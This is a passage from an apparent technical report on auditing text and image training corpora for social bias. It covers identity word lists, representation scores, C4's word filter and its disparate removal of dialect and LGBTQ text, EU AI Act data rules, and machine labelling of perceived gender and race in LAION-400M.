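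Most of these measurements work without labels, but few concern people. A developer could report a corpus's average sentence length, vocabulary and duplicates without learning how it portrays anyone. Díaz and colleagues present SoUnD as an extension of this work that focuses on social groups. An auditor can use the two together, choosing a question with the help of SoUnD and calculating the answer with methods from *Measuring Data*.

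*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter summary, the data bias profile, for datasets used to train classifiers. The first of its three scores is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. In Adult, a US census dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, 68 per cent of the people are men, so the score for gender is 0.36.

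The second score is meant to detect label bias, where the labels are systematically wrong in a way that disadvantages one group. The auditor trains a classifier and checks whether it separates high earners from low earners less well among women than among men. For the third score, the auditor trains another classifier to guess each person's gender from the remaining columns. Given a random man and a random woman from Adult, this classifier can tell which is which 93 per cent of the time, so deleting the gender column would not stop a model from treating men and women differently.

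All three scores require group labels, and the second also requires a right answer for each person. An auditor of a web corpus would have to infer the groups and would still have no right answers to check, so the profile cannot replace labels.

The experiments behind it are still relevant to the choice of questions. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged the training data of several datasets and tested the resulting models on undamaged data. For Adult, they measured the share of high earners that a model recognised among men, minus the same share among women:

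| Change to the training data | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08 |
| 80 per cent of the women removed | 0.09 |
| All women removed | 0.21 |
| 20 per cent of high-earning women relabelled as low earners | 0.21 |
| All high-earning women relabelled as low earners | 0.55 |

Ceccon and colleagues found that, in one dataset, mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women did as much damage as leaving out all women. In most of their other datasets, removing the disadvantaged group changed little. They conclude that researchers overemphasise under-representation in training data, but warn that this is no reason to neglect inclusion. Their datasets were tables and medical images with fixed right answers, so the result may not hold for a language model trained on web text. Still, it is a reason for an audit to go beyond counting who is in the data.

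### What a question list leaves open

None of these proposals sets a threshold above which a skew counts as a problem. Ceccon and colleagues suggest that users of the data bias profile choose a limit to suit the population they have in mind. Equality looks like the natural target because the profile's first score is zero when two groups have equal shares. They describe the profile as a proof of concept. Díaz and colleagues leave the question of which distributions harm a model to future research.

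SoUnD also has no fixed list of groups. Díaz and colleagues left it out on purpose because the identities that matter differ between countries and the words for them change. A list of disability terms written thirty years ago would be quite different today. The drawback is that two auditors can apply the same framework to the same corpus, examine different groups and reach opposite conclusions.

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) find in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* that researchers often give no reason for the groups they select and define them too broadly. Their own study covers two genders, three age groups and the five religions they consider most widespread. They explain that they wanted to cover many people with a manageable number of categories. The results leave out Sikhs and people without a religion, but readers can see this omission and the reason for it.

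SoUnD offered no workable method for two of its questions in 2023. Díaz and colleagues knew of no comprehensive classifier for dialects and no reliable way to detect hateful symbols in images. AI models have become much better at interpreting text and images since then, so an auditor should try a current one on a hand-checked sample before dropping either question. Even if a model identifies every swastika, the auditor still has to judge each one in context, because the same shape is a religious symbol in much of Asia.

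### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act makes some of this work compulsory, mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The companies that provide these systems must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

This duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it a few days beforehand. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public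 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Even then, the duty will seldom reach the web corpora behind large models. If a company builds a high-risk system without training a model, the Act's data rules apply only to its test data. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank, using as their example a recruitment tool that relies on another company's language model. They turned the Act's requirements into 488 questions, including whether the test data is representative of the conditions in which the system will operate.

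A company in that position could hardly audit the model's training data anyway. The developer of a general-purpose model must document how it obtained and selected its data and, where applicable, how it checked for bias. Punzi and colleagues point out that this documentation goes only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Companies that build on the model get a shorter version with general information about where the data came from.

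The Act also does not specify a method. Görge and colleagues complain that the standards and codes of practice contain no concrete guidance on detecting bias in unstructured data. A company can therefore use a list such as SoUnD to organise its work, but it cannot assume that completing the list will satisfy a regulator.

The July 2026 amendment also changed the rules on sensitive personal data, which includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not gender or age. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to look for bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to providers of all other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI systems. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, so companies can already use it to prepare for the later duty. The article states that it creates no obligation to look for bias in systems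 that are not high-risk.

The permission is an exception with strict conditions. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies had recommended in January 2026 that such use should remain strictly necessary, and the final text includes that requirement. A company that relies on Article 4a must also:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
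- limit reuse, pseudonymise the data and control who has access to it
- keep the data from all other parties
- record why it needed the data
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first

These conditions help a company audit its own data but do little for anyone else. A company can record the ethnic origin of people in a sample of its training data and compare how the data portrays each group, but it may not hand those labels to an independent auditor or publish them with the dataset. Article 4a covers only those who provide or use AI systems and models, so a university researcher auditing LAION-400M would need a different legal basis to record the same information.

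## Counting words and tracing sources in text

An auditor can learn a good deal about a text corpus without inferring a label for each document. A program can count the words that refer to a group, look up the web addresses that many corpora record, and compare a corpus before and after filtering.

### Building a list of identity words

A term list contains words that refer to a group, such as "woman" and "she". A program searches the corpus for each word and adds up the matches. Auditors often write the words as patterns that cover several forms. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 with 22 such patterns, including `wom[ae]n`, which matches both "woman" and "women".

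A word-counting program ignores meaning. Searches for Black, white and straight people also match "black coffee", "white paint" and "a straight road", and a careless search for "men" also matches "document". Such false matches are especially likely in captions. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found "Black" among the 500 most common words in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, and such words often describe objects there. An auditor can require a second word, as in "black woman", but will then miss people described in any other way.

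Published lists also contain mistakes. Görge and colleagues, a team led by Germany's Fraunhofer institute for data analysis, found lists that count "nurse" as a word for women or include "cow" and "bull" as a gendered pair. They found no extensive lists for age, and the religion lists left out some of the faiths they wanted to cover. Their pipeline, published in December 2025, therefore starts by making new lists.

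They first set six criteria. Each word has to name the group or a member of it, be correct English, refer to only one of the groups, carry no stereotype, and be neither a compound nor a person's name. The work then has four steps:

- GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, receives the criteria with good and bad examples and proposes 300 words for each group. It does this 15 times.
- A program deletes duplicates and any word that never occurs in a reference corpus.
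- The program makes a shortlist. For gender it takes the most frequent words. For age and religion it takes the first 100 that the model proposed, because sorting by frequency put vague words such as "community" at the top of the list for Christianity.
- A person checks the shortlist against the criteria.

The last step, in which a person removes ambiguous words, matters most. For gender, the checker kept only 142 of 324 word pairs. From the other lists, the checker deleted words such as "parent", which fits almost any adult age, "respected" for old people, "European" for Christians and "monk" for Buddhists. Newer models would probably produce fewer such words, but someone still has to decide which words are ambiguous. Here one member of the research team decided, and another person might have chosen differently.

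Even a careful word list misses some references to people. The checker deleted "manageress" as archaic, which makes sense for recent web pages but not for a corpus of old novels. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that their lists would miss a stereotype about women that refers to them by an insult. English also has few words that apply only to the middle-aged, so after the check the age lists contained 83 words for the young, 81 for the old and 19 for those in between.

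Writers leave some groups unnamed because they see no reason to mention them. English pronouns reveal an engineer's gender even in an article about bridges, but the article probably won't mention the engineer's religion. A count of religious words therefore measures how often people write about religion, which is a poor guide to how many believers appear in the text. Majorities are especially easy to miss, since many writers specify that a doctor is Black but not that a doctor is white.

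### The Demographic Representation Score

Görge and colleagues summarise the counts in a single number, the Demographic Representation Score. They adapted it from HELM, a collection of tests for language models, where it measures a model's output. For $M$ groups, the score is

$$DR = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\frac{\text{count}_i}{\sum_{j}\text{count}_j}-\frac{1}{M}\right|$$

where $\text{count}_i$ is the number of matches for group $i$. The formula compares each group's share of the matches with an equal share. The result is the fraction of matches that would have to switch groups to make all the groups equal, so 0 means perfect balance.

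They tested it on Small Heap, a collection of web text, news and Wikipedia articles with 50 million tokens:

| Attribute | Matches | Score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 592,243 male, 235,461 female | 0.216 | 0.5 |
| Age | 42,281 young, 6,977 middle-aged, 12,101 old | 0.355 | 0.67 |
| Religion | 16,725 Christian, 5,416 Muslim, 4,227 Jewish, 724 Hindu, 377 Buddhist | 0.409 | 0.8 |

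Male words make up 72 per cent of the gendered words matched, so about 22 per cent of the matches would have to change from male to female for an even split.

Scores for different attributes are not directly comparable, because the maximum score rises with the number of groups, $M$. The maximum is $1 - 1/M$, which occurs when every match belongs to one group. Görge and colleagues give it as $1/M$, which is correct only for two groups, and their scores for age and religion exceed that limit. Religion has the highest score in the table, but age is slightly closer to its maximum, at 53 per cent of it compared with 51 per cent for religion.

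An equal split is also a debatable target. Jewish terms make up 15 per cent of the religious matches, so the formula counts Judaism as under-represented against an equal share of 20 per cent, although Jews are far less than 1 per cent of the world's population. Görge and colleagues note that an auditor can use population shares instead. That would not solve the shortage of words for middle age.

The score responds to a known change: it fell from 0.216 to 0.145 for gender in a version of Small Heap that other researchers had rewritten with gender-neutral words. The length of the list matters little. Once the gender lists had 30 words each, adding another word changed the score by less than 0.00001. This helps an auditor with a short list, but it also means that a few very common words determine the result. If one of them is ambiguous, adding hundreds of rarer words won't correct the error.

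A better score doesn't guarantee a better corpus. Görge and colleagues tried to balance Small Heap by replacing words for larger groups with words for smaller ones. Simple substitution cut the age score from 0.355 to 0.054, but a person who reviewed 100 sentences judged only 23 per cent of the decisions correct. For religion, the figure was 6 per cent. A more cautious method, in which a language model checked grammar and context, made the right decision for age 78 per cent of the time, but it changed so few sentences that the score fell only to 0.334.

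### Searching and counting at scale

Small Heap is tiny compared with the corpora used to train large models. Elazar and colleagues built a set of tools, also called What's In My Big Data, for collections of many terabytes. The tools perform two basic operations.

A search program builds an index of the corpus, like the one at the back of a book, that lists the documents in which each word occurs. An auditor can then find every document with a given phrase without rereading the whole corpus. The index finds only exact matches, so a search for "wheelchair user" will not return "uses a wheelchair".

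The second is counting, which uses a technique called map-reduce. The program divides the corpus into parts, counts them in parallel on many processors, and adds up the results. Some counts, such as those of all ten-word sequences, would not fit in memory. For these, the program converts each sequence into a short code and counts the codes. Two different sequences occasionally receive the same code, which makes the counts slightly inaccurate.

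Elazar and colleagues ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora, including C4, LAION-2B-en and collections of academic papers and computer code. Running them all on C4 took about 47 hours on a machine with 224 processors and cost an estimated $443, not counting the search index. An outside auditor can afford this if the corpus is public.

One analysis found that about half the documents in LAION-2B-en and RedPajama, an open text corpus, are duplicates. A million captions in LAION-2B-en consist of the words "Front Cover". An auditor should report word counts both with and without duplicates, because copies inflate the count but a model trained on them learns from the same text repeatedly.

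Elazar and colleagues measured toxic language with a list of possibly offensive words and with a classifier. They counted a document as toxic if it contained one listed word or one sentence that the classifier flagged:

| Corpus | Toxic documents, word list | Toxic documents, classifier | Listed words per million tokens | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 13.8% | 16.5% | 477 | 634 |
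| RedPajama (mixed) | 7.9% | 10.3% | 291 | 514 |
| C4 (web pages) | 0.01% | 5.75% | 1 | 227 |
| peS2o (academic papers) | 17.0% | 9.6% | 136 | 4,582 |
| LAION-2B-en (captions) | 0.9% | 1.1% | 946 | 10 |

Academic papers have the highest share of documents classed as toxic by the word list among the ten corpora. This is probably mainly because a long paper has many more chances to include a listed word than a ten-token caption. Per million tokens, the captions contain about seven times as many listed words as the papers. Both calculations are correct, but an auditor who published only the first would mislead readers about the text a model is trained on.

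C4 scores low on the word list because its makers had already deleted pages containing similar words. An auditor who checks a corpus with the same list used to filter it will find nothing, however hostile the remaining text. The classifier flagged 5.75 per cent of C4's documents. Some may be hostile pages that contain no listed word, and others may be the classifier's mistakes.

Elazar and colleagues also measured how positive or negative sentences are when they mention men or women, a major religion or a racial group. For race, they searched for combinations such as a racial term followed by "man" or "people", which excludes most uses of "black" as a colour, as in "black coffee". Software then gave each sentence a sentiment score. Most groups had neutral or slightly positive averages, but sentences with terms containing "black" scored lower in every corpus they analysed this way.

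That consistency could reflect how people write about Black people, or it could come from the software. Simple sentiment programs look up words in a dictionary of scores. If the dictionary gives "black" a negative score because of phrases such as "a black mood", every sentence with the word will score lower, whatever its meaning. An auditor can test for this by scoring the terms on their own. Results may also depend on which words are scored. The makers of The Pile, one of the ten corpora, had earlier found slightly negative sentiment for most groups. Elazar and colleagues think the results differ because The Pile's makers scored the words that most often appeared near each term.

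### Where the text came from

A web address can reveal who published a page, and sometimes where. To find out which countries C4's pages come from, Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 175,000 addresses and looked up the location of each server. The United States hosted 51.3 per cent of the pages, or about 90,000. India hosted 3.4 per cent of the American number (about 3,000 pages), the Philippines 0.1 per cent, Pakistan 0.06 per cent and Nigeria 0.03 per cent (about 27 pages), although these countries also have tens of millions of English speakers.

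A server's location is weak evidence of where an author lives. If a teacher in Lagos writes a blog on an American platform, the lookup counts the posts as American. Many companies also rent space in foreign data centres or keep copies of a site in several countries, and the lookup may find only the nearest copy. These errors inflate the counts for countries with large hosting industries, so C4 probably contains more Nigerian writing than the lookup counted, but nobody can tell how much more from the addresses alone.

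The author of a web page and the server that hosts it can be in different countries. The largest single source in C4, for example, is Google's patent site, which includes machine translations of foreign patents. More than a tenth of the patents from this site come from offices that require filings in a language other than English, though some applicants may have supplied their own English versions. A patent that an engineer in Osaka wrote in Japanese can therefore appear in C4 as English text from an American company's website.

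The ending of a web address is no better guide, since anyone can register a ".com". That ending accounts for 60 to 78 per cent of documents in the five corpora for which Elazar and colleagues had web addresses. They also looked up server locations for 100,000 addresses from each of these corpora. Most of the servers were again in the United States, and most of the rest were in other English-speaking countries. The agreement shows that C4 is not unusual, but it doesn't make server location a more accurate guide, because all five results have the same weakness.

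Source records are more reliable than word counts for questions about publishers. An auditor can measure exactly how much of a corpus comes from a particular newspaper, a government or a religious organisation's website, and then read a sample of those pages. Such a count would show an auditor who expected C4 to consist of ordinary web writing that it also contains patents.

### What C4's word filter removed

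An audit of the finished corpus cannot show what its makers removed. C4's filter removed pages containing any word from a list of "bad" words, which was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene phrases. The list includes slurs, but also "sex". To study the filter's effect, Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without it and compared the two versions.

The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8 per cent, but 21 per cent of the text. The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for the rest. One would expect this, because the filter deletes a whole document for a single banned word, and long documents are more likely to contain one.

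Dodge and colleagues then used a program to sort 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters, grouping those with similar vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 per cent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion or infant care. Some of the remaining clusters contained hate speech, and a page in a medical cluster may still be obscene, but the filter clearly removed a lot of text that its makers had no reason to exclude.

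To see which groups this affected, Dodge and colleagues calculated the PMI between each identity term and deletion. Words for sexual orientations had the highest values, well above those for racial and ethnic groups. Dodge and colleagues also read a random sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22 per cent of those with "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. The filter was right about most of this small sample, but it also deleted discussions of same-sex marriage and dating.

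Dodge and colleagues also checked whether the filter removed some varieties of English more than others. They could not identify who wrote the documents, so they used a model that estimates how likely a text is to be in each of four varieties of English, and assigned each document to the most likely one. Other researchers had trained the model on 60 million tweets with known locations and census data on race and ethnicity. The filter had removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English.

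A model trained on tweets may not recognise the same dialects on web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested this by asking three native speakers of African American English to read texts from C4 that such a model had assigned to the dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 45 per cent of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 50 and 60 per cent, but in only 23 per cent of those to which it gave 90 per cent or more. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The model had apparently learned what African American users tweet about, as well as how they write.

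These errors make the published 42 per cent hard to interpret, because it is compatible with very different removal rates for documents that really belong to the dialect. Suppose that 40 per cent of the documents assigned to the dialect are genuine. If the filter removed the misclassified documents at the White-aligned rate of 6.2 per cent, it must have removed 96 per cent of the genuine ones. If it removed 60 per cent of the misclassified documents, perhaps because they were full of explicit lyrics, it removed only 15 per cent of the genuine ones.

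Deas and colleagues found better evidence that the filter affected the dialect. They used a different program to detect 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and all of them were less common after filtering. This program was not designed for web pages either, but it detects grammar, so a list of rappers' names is less likely to cause errors. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

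The filter partly achieved its makers' aim by lowering the share of texts that the same readers thought reinforced stereotypes or were inappropriate for a language model to imitate. They still considered 24.5 per cent of the texts in the filtered corpus stereotypical and 28.9 per cent inappropriate. These figures are rough because the readers hardly agreed with one another on either question. They agreed much more on who had written the texts, and thought that native speakers were unlikely to have written 51 per cent of those with features of the dialect. Some of these were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

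### Newer filters

Developers now often use models to select pages for quality. For example, *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that the filter for DCLM-Baseline, an open corpus, is a classifier trained to recognise pages that resemble machine-written answers to instructions or popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. For FineWeb-Edu, according to *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), a language model rated the educational value of pages and a smaller model learned to predict the ratings. Either filter could penalise African American English, even though dialect is not a criterion in either, because few of the texts used as examples of quality are likely to be written in it.

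Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality. On web pages from RedPajama-v2, 13 of them gave lower average scores to African American English than to White-aligned English, so they would be more likely to remove the African American English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia is so formal.

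This result has the same weakness as the figures for C4. Deas and colleagues used the model trained on tweets to choose the pages, keeping only those with a probability of at least 80 per cent. In that range, their own readers had recognised the dialect in less than a third of the C4 texts. Some filters may therefore have been marking down keyword lists. A second experiment used rap lyrics, tweets and interviews with African Americans, so the texts' origin was clearer. Most filters preferred the interviews, but the experiment had no comparable interviews with white speakers, so it cannot show whether the filters treat the two groups differently.

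The model assigned 0.18 per cent of documents to African American English in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, 0.07 per cent in C4, 0.03 per cent in FineWeb and 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu. The educational filter that turns FineWeb into FineWeb-Edu appears to cut the share by a factor of about thirty. Lyrics and lists of search terms would also score poorly for educational value, so part of the drop may not be due to dialect.

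In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters for harmful content on sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl archive. The filters included C4's word list and the toxicity classifier of Dolma, another open corpus. They kept the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged. Among these, C4's list flagged 76.8 per cent of the sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those that mention cisgender people.

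These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they don't show what share of all text about each group the list would remove. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The four filters together flag 10 sentences about the first group, and C4's list flags 8 of those. They flag 100 about the second group, and the list flags 50 of those. The list's rate among flagged sentences is 80 per cent for the first group and 50 per cent for the second, but it would remove about six times as many sentences about the second group.

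The most extreme result needs similar caution. C4's list flagged 99.3 per cent of the sentences in this set that mention Central Americans, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1 per cent. The list only matches words, so nearly all of these sentences must contain a listed word. The percentage would be the same whether they are pornographic advertisements or reports about sexual violence.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of the content that the filters flagged, such as a review praising a drag queen as one of a story's most compelling characters. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the students would probably have kept less of a random sample of flagged text. The students also judged single sentences, whereas C4's rule deletes the whole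 page.

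## Labelling the people in an image collection by machine

Counting words works less well for pictures than for text, because captions often leave out the people. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, paid workers to record the perceived gender and skin colour of people in COCO, and compared the results with gender labels that earlier researchers had derived from its captions. The workers' answers yielded a single gender for 10,780 images. The labels from the captions matched for only 3,591 of these, or one in three. The caption writers mentioned race for only 0.03 per cent of the people who looked white and 0.54 per cent of those who looked Black. COCO is a favourable case, because its makers paid people to write five captions for each image, whereas a web image has only its alt text.

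The most direct remedy is to create the missing labels. Girrbach and colleagues did this in October 2025 for the 375.7 million images they had recovered from LAION-400M. They used models to find the people and label each one's perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity, while human annotators checked only samples.

### Finding the people

Girrbach and colleagues first ran YOLO11, a program that draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object it recognises. They kept every box that the program rated at least 25 per cent likely to show a person. They set this threshold low because later steps could discard a box around a statue but could not recover a person the program had missed. This produced 276.8 million boxes, although the figure in an appendix to the paper is 267.4 million.

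One annotator checked the boxes that the detector had drawn around people in 200 images. The boxes were right in 82.5 per cent of the images. In 10 per cent, a box surrounded something that was not a person, and in 7.5 per cent at least one person had no box. Such errors would distort the audit if the detector missed some groups more often than others. Girrbach and colleagues therefore ran the detector on two collections in which people had already verified the boxes. It found men slightly more reliably than women in one collection and women more reliably than men in the other, so it is unlikely to be a major source of skew.

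Many boxes were too small to show what a person looks like. To choose a cut-off, the team took 1,286 images of people that annotators had labelled with perceived gender, shrank them step by step, and had a model predict the label at each size. Once the shorter side fell below 30 pixels, the model matched the annotators less than 90 per cent of the time. Removing every box with a side under 30 pixels left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

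That step discarded more than a quarter of the boxes, mostly those around people in the background. The audit therefore reveals little about who is in the background, which could matter if one group tends to appear further from the camera.

### From three models to one classifier

To label gender, Girrbach and colleagues selected three million boxes and asked three vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, a multiple-choice question about each box. The models were small versions of InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6. The possible answers were only men, only women, both, or nobody whose gender was clear. The team shuffled the options each time because such models may favour a particular letter.

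All three models agreed on "men", "women" or "unclear" for 2.18 million boxes, or 73 per cent. The team drew 25,000 boxes at random for each of these labels. LLaVA rarely gave the label "both", so the team replaced it with a fourth model for this category and filled a quarter of the category's sample with boxes on which only two of the three models agreed.

They fine-tuned SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, by training it further on 80 per cent of the resulting 100,000 boxes. This produced a classifier that chooses one of the four answers, and the team ran it on all 199.9 million boxes. Asking three vision-language models both the gender and the race question for every box would have required 1.2 billion answers.

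Labelling race took an extra step because a random sample would have contained few people from the smaller groups. The team used seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. For each category, they searched the captions for country names and words such as "Latina" or "Persian", then sampled a million boxes from the matching images. A box became a training example only if all three models assigned it the category that the keyword suggested. If the caption mentioned India, for instance, all three had to label the box "South Asian". This filter kept 33.5 per cent of the candidates for the Black category but only 2.7 per cent of those for the Latino category. The final set had 25,000 boxes for each category and another 25,000 labelled "unclear".

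Another model, a larger version of InternVL3, generated a description of each person. The team later used these descriptions to look for topics associated with particular groups.

### Accuracy on easy cases

The gender classifier gave the expected answer for 97.2 per cent of the test boxes. The race classifier scored 87.4 per cent on the boxes used to choose its settings and 87.3 per cent on the final test. Guessing would score 25 per cent for gender and 12.5 per cent for race.

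These scores probably overstate the classifiers' accuracy on the whole collection. The test boxes came from the same pool as the training boxes, so nearly all of them were cases on which the models had agreed, and few showed blurred, half-hidden or ambiguous people. If the gender classifier were right for 97.2 per cent of the boxes on which the models agreed and 70 per cent of the others, its accuracy across the three million boxes would be about 90 per cent.

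Models can also agree and still be wrong. If all three treat long hair as a sign that someone is a woman, the test labels a long-haired man as a woman and marks a classifier that makes the same mistake as correct. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, found that CLIP often made this kind of error with people whose hairstyle did not fit the stereotype for their pronouns.

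The results for Latinos suggest that the test was easy. Hardly any candidates passed the filter for this category, yet the classifier recognised 91 per cent of the test boxes, one of its best results. The boxes that passed probably showed people whose appearance the models strongly associated with Latinos. Not all the rejected boxes were difficult to classify, since a caption that mentions Mexico may accompany a picture of Canadian tourists.

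The test also had equal numbers of people in every category, which makes the labels for small groups look more reliable than they are. The published scores imply that the classifier wrongly labelled about 1.1 per cent of the people in other categories as Latino. At the same error rates, a collection of 100,000 people that is 2 per cent Latino would get 1,820 correct "Latino" labels and about 1,100 wrong ones, so more than a third of those labels would be wrong. An auditor can use a hand-checked sample to partly correct the totals.

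Tests on labels from human annotators avoid some of these problems. The gender classifier agreed with these labels for 95 per cent of the people in one collection and 90 per cent in another, called FACET. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower figure to mistakes in FACET's labels. Several other models disagreed with those labels about as often, and some of the labels the researchers checked seemed wrong. The other models' results are weak support for this explanation, because models can share a bias.

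### Agreement with people

Girrbach and colleagues also asked two people to label 648 images, chosen to cover the classifiers' different answers. For gender, the annotators disagreed with the classifier only over the labels "unclear" and "mixed". They never chose "woman" where it had chosen "man", or the reverse.

For race, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

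$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own mix of answers but assigned them to images at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two people each label 100 photographs of engineers "man" or "woman", and each chooses "man" for 80. By chance, they would be expected to both choose "man" for 64 and "woman" for 4, so the expected chance agreement, $p_e$, is 0.68. If they agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. If each had chosen "man" for only 50, the same 90 matches would give a kappa of 0.80, because fewer matches would be expected by chance.

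The classifier's average kappa with the annotators was 0.638, almost as high as the annotators' kappa with each other, which was 0.654. If all eight answers were equally common, the classifier would agree with an annotator on about 68 per cent of the images, and two annotators would agree on about 70 per cent. The classifier's figure is far below the 87 per cent on the original test. The annotators often confused the same categories as the classifier did, such as East Asian with Southeast Asian, and White with Latino or Middle Eastern.

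A larger study shows how much agreement depends on the question. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, had three workers label each of 35,347 people in Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with alt text. The kappa in their results is a version for more than two annotators:

| Attribute | All three workers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, two categories | 92.5% | 0.89 |
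| Skin tone, lighter or darker | 80.0% | 0.59 |
| Age, five categories | 48.8% | 0.44 |
| Ethnicity, eight categories | 50.9% | 0.41 |
| Skin tone, six types | 27.1% | 0.24 |

Workers could also answer "unsure" to each question. Agreement on ethnicity was high for such a subjective attribute, and Garcia and colleagues suspect this is because most of their workers lived in the United States. Models show a similar gap between gender and race. In *BiasIG* (2026), five models not adapted to the task matched annotators on sex for 87 to 100 per cent of 1,000 generated images, and on race for 71 to 89 per cent.

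A classifier that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other can still distort a statistic more than they would. When many people label a collection, some of their individual quirks cancel out. A single classifier repeats its mistakes across 200 million boxes, so even a slight tendency to label Latinos as White will change the totals.

### Who appears in LAION-400M

About 42 per cent of the boxes show men and 35 per cent show women, while the rest are mixed or unclear. Men therefore make up 55 per cent of the people with a clear gender label. Only 17 per cent of the images show both men and women. Since a caption describes the whole image, this gives a model many chances to link a caption with one gender.

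The classifier gave more than half the boxes no clear race label. It labelled about 28 per cent of all boxes as White, four times as many as it labelled as Black, the next largest group. White people therefore make up at least 56 per cent of the boxes with a clear race label. Their true share may be higher, because on the test boxes the classifier put White people in the "unclear" category more often than it did people from other groups.

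Girrbach and colleagues also ran their software on CC12M, a web collection of 12 million images, and found a similar composition, with somewhat more White people. LAION-400M is therefore probably not unusual, although any systematic error in the classifiers would affect both results.

### Crime words and sentiment in the captions

Next, the researchers looked for images whose captions contained any of 63 words connected with crime, such as "terrorist", "thief" and "arrest". They left out images with unclear or mixed groups and calculated each group's relative change from its baseline share. The share of men was 57 per cent higher, which means that men appeared in more than four-fifths of these images. The results for race were:

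| Perceived race or ethnicity | Change in share when the caption contains a crime word |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The share of people perceived as Middle Eastern roughly tripled, but they are a small group in the collection, so this could mean a rise from 3 to 9 per cent. The share perceived as White fell by about 12 percentage points, which is a smaller relative change.

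The word list includes "prosecution", "acquittal" and "assault", so a picture of a lawyer, a victim or a soldier with an assault rifle would match. It also includes "battery", which matches advertisements for phone batteries. Girrbach and colleagues mention that images of people who look Middle Eastern often show signs of armed conflict, so some of the association may come from war reporting. A model trained on these image-text pairs could still learn to connect the group with violence.

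The race classifier may have added to the association. Its training examples for "Middle Eastern" came from captions that mentioned countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen, and some were probably news photographs of war. If the classifier learned to treat a uniform or a rifle as a sign of being Middle Eastern, it would apply the label too often in violent scenes. An auditor could test for this by covering everything except the faces and labelling the same people again.

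The researchers also measured the sentiment of the captions with VADER, a dictionary-based program. On its scale from −1 to 1, captions of women averaged 0.12 and captions of men 0.06. The program rated 21 per cent of the women's captions and 33 per cent of the men's as negative. Captions of people perceived as Middle Eastern were the most negative, averaging 0.03, with 40 per cent rated negative. Captions of people perceived as White or Southeast Asian had the highest averages, at about 0.11.

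These results overlap with the crime results, because a word such as "murderer" counts in both. The difference between men and women remained when the researchers used a trained sentiment classifier instead of a dictionary. Positive captions can still be demeaning. Another program, built to detect hate speech against women and immigrants, flagged captions of women more often than captions of men, and many of the high-scoring captions were sexual.

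### What a sample can and cannot replace

Earlier projects covered only part of such a collection. Girrbach and colleagues mention one that assigned a single gender to each of 1.83 million pictures of occupations in LAION-5B, and another that found 50 million faces in LAION-400M but used them mainly to train a face-analysis model. Other projects inferred gender only from pronouns in the captions.

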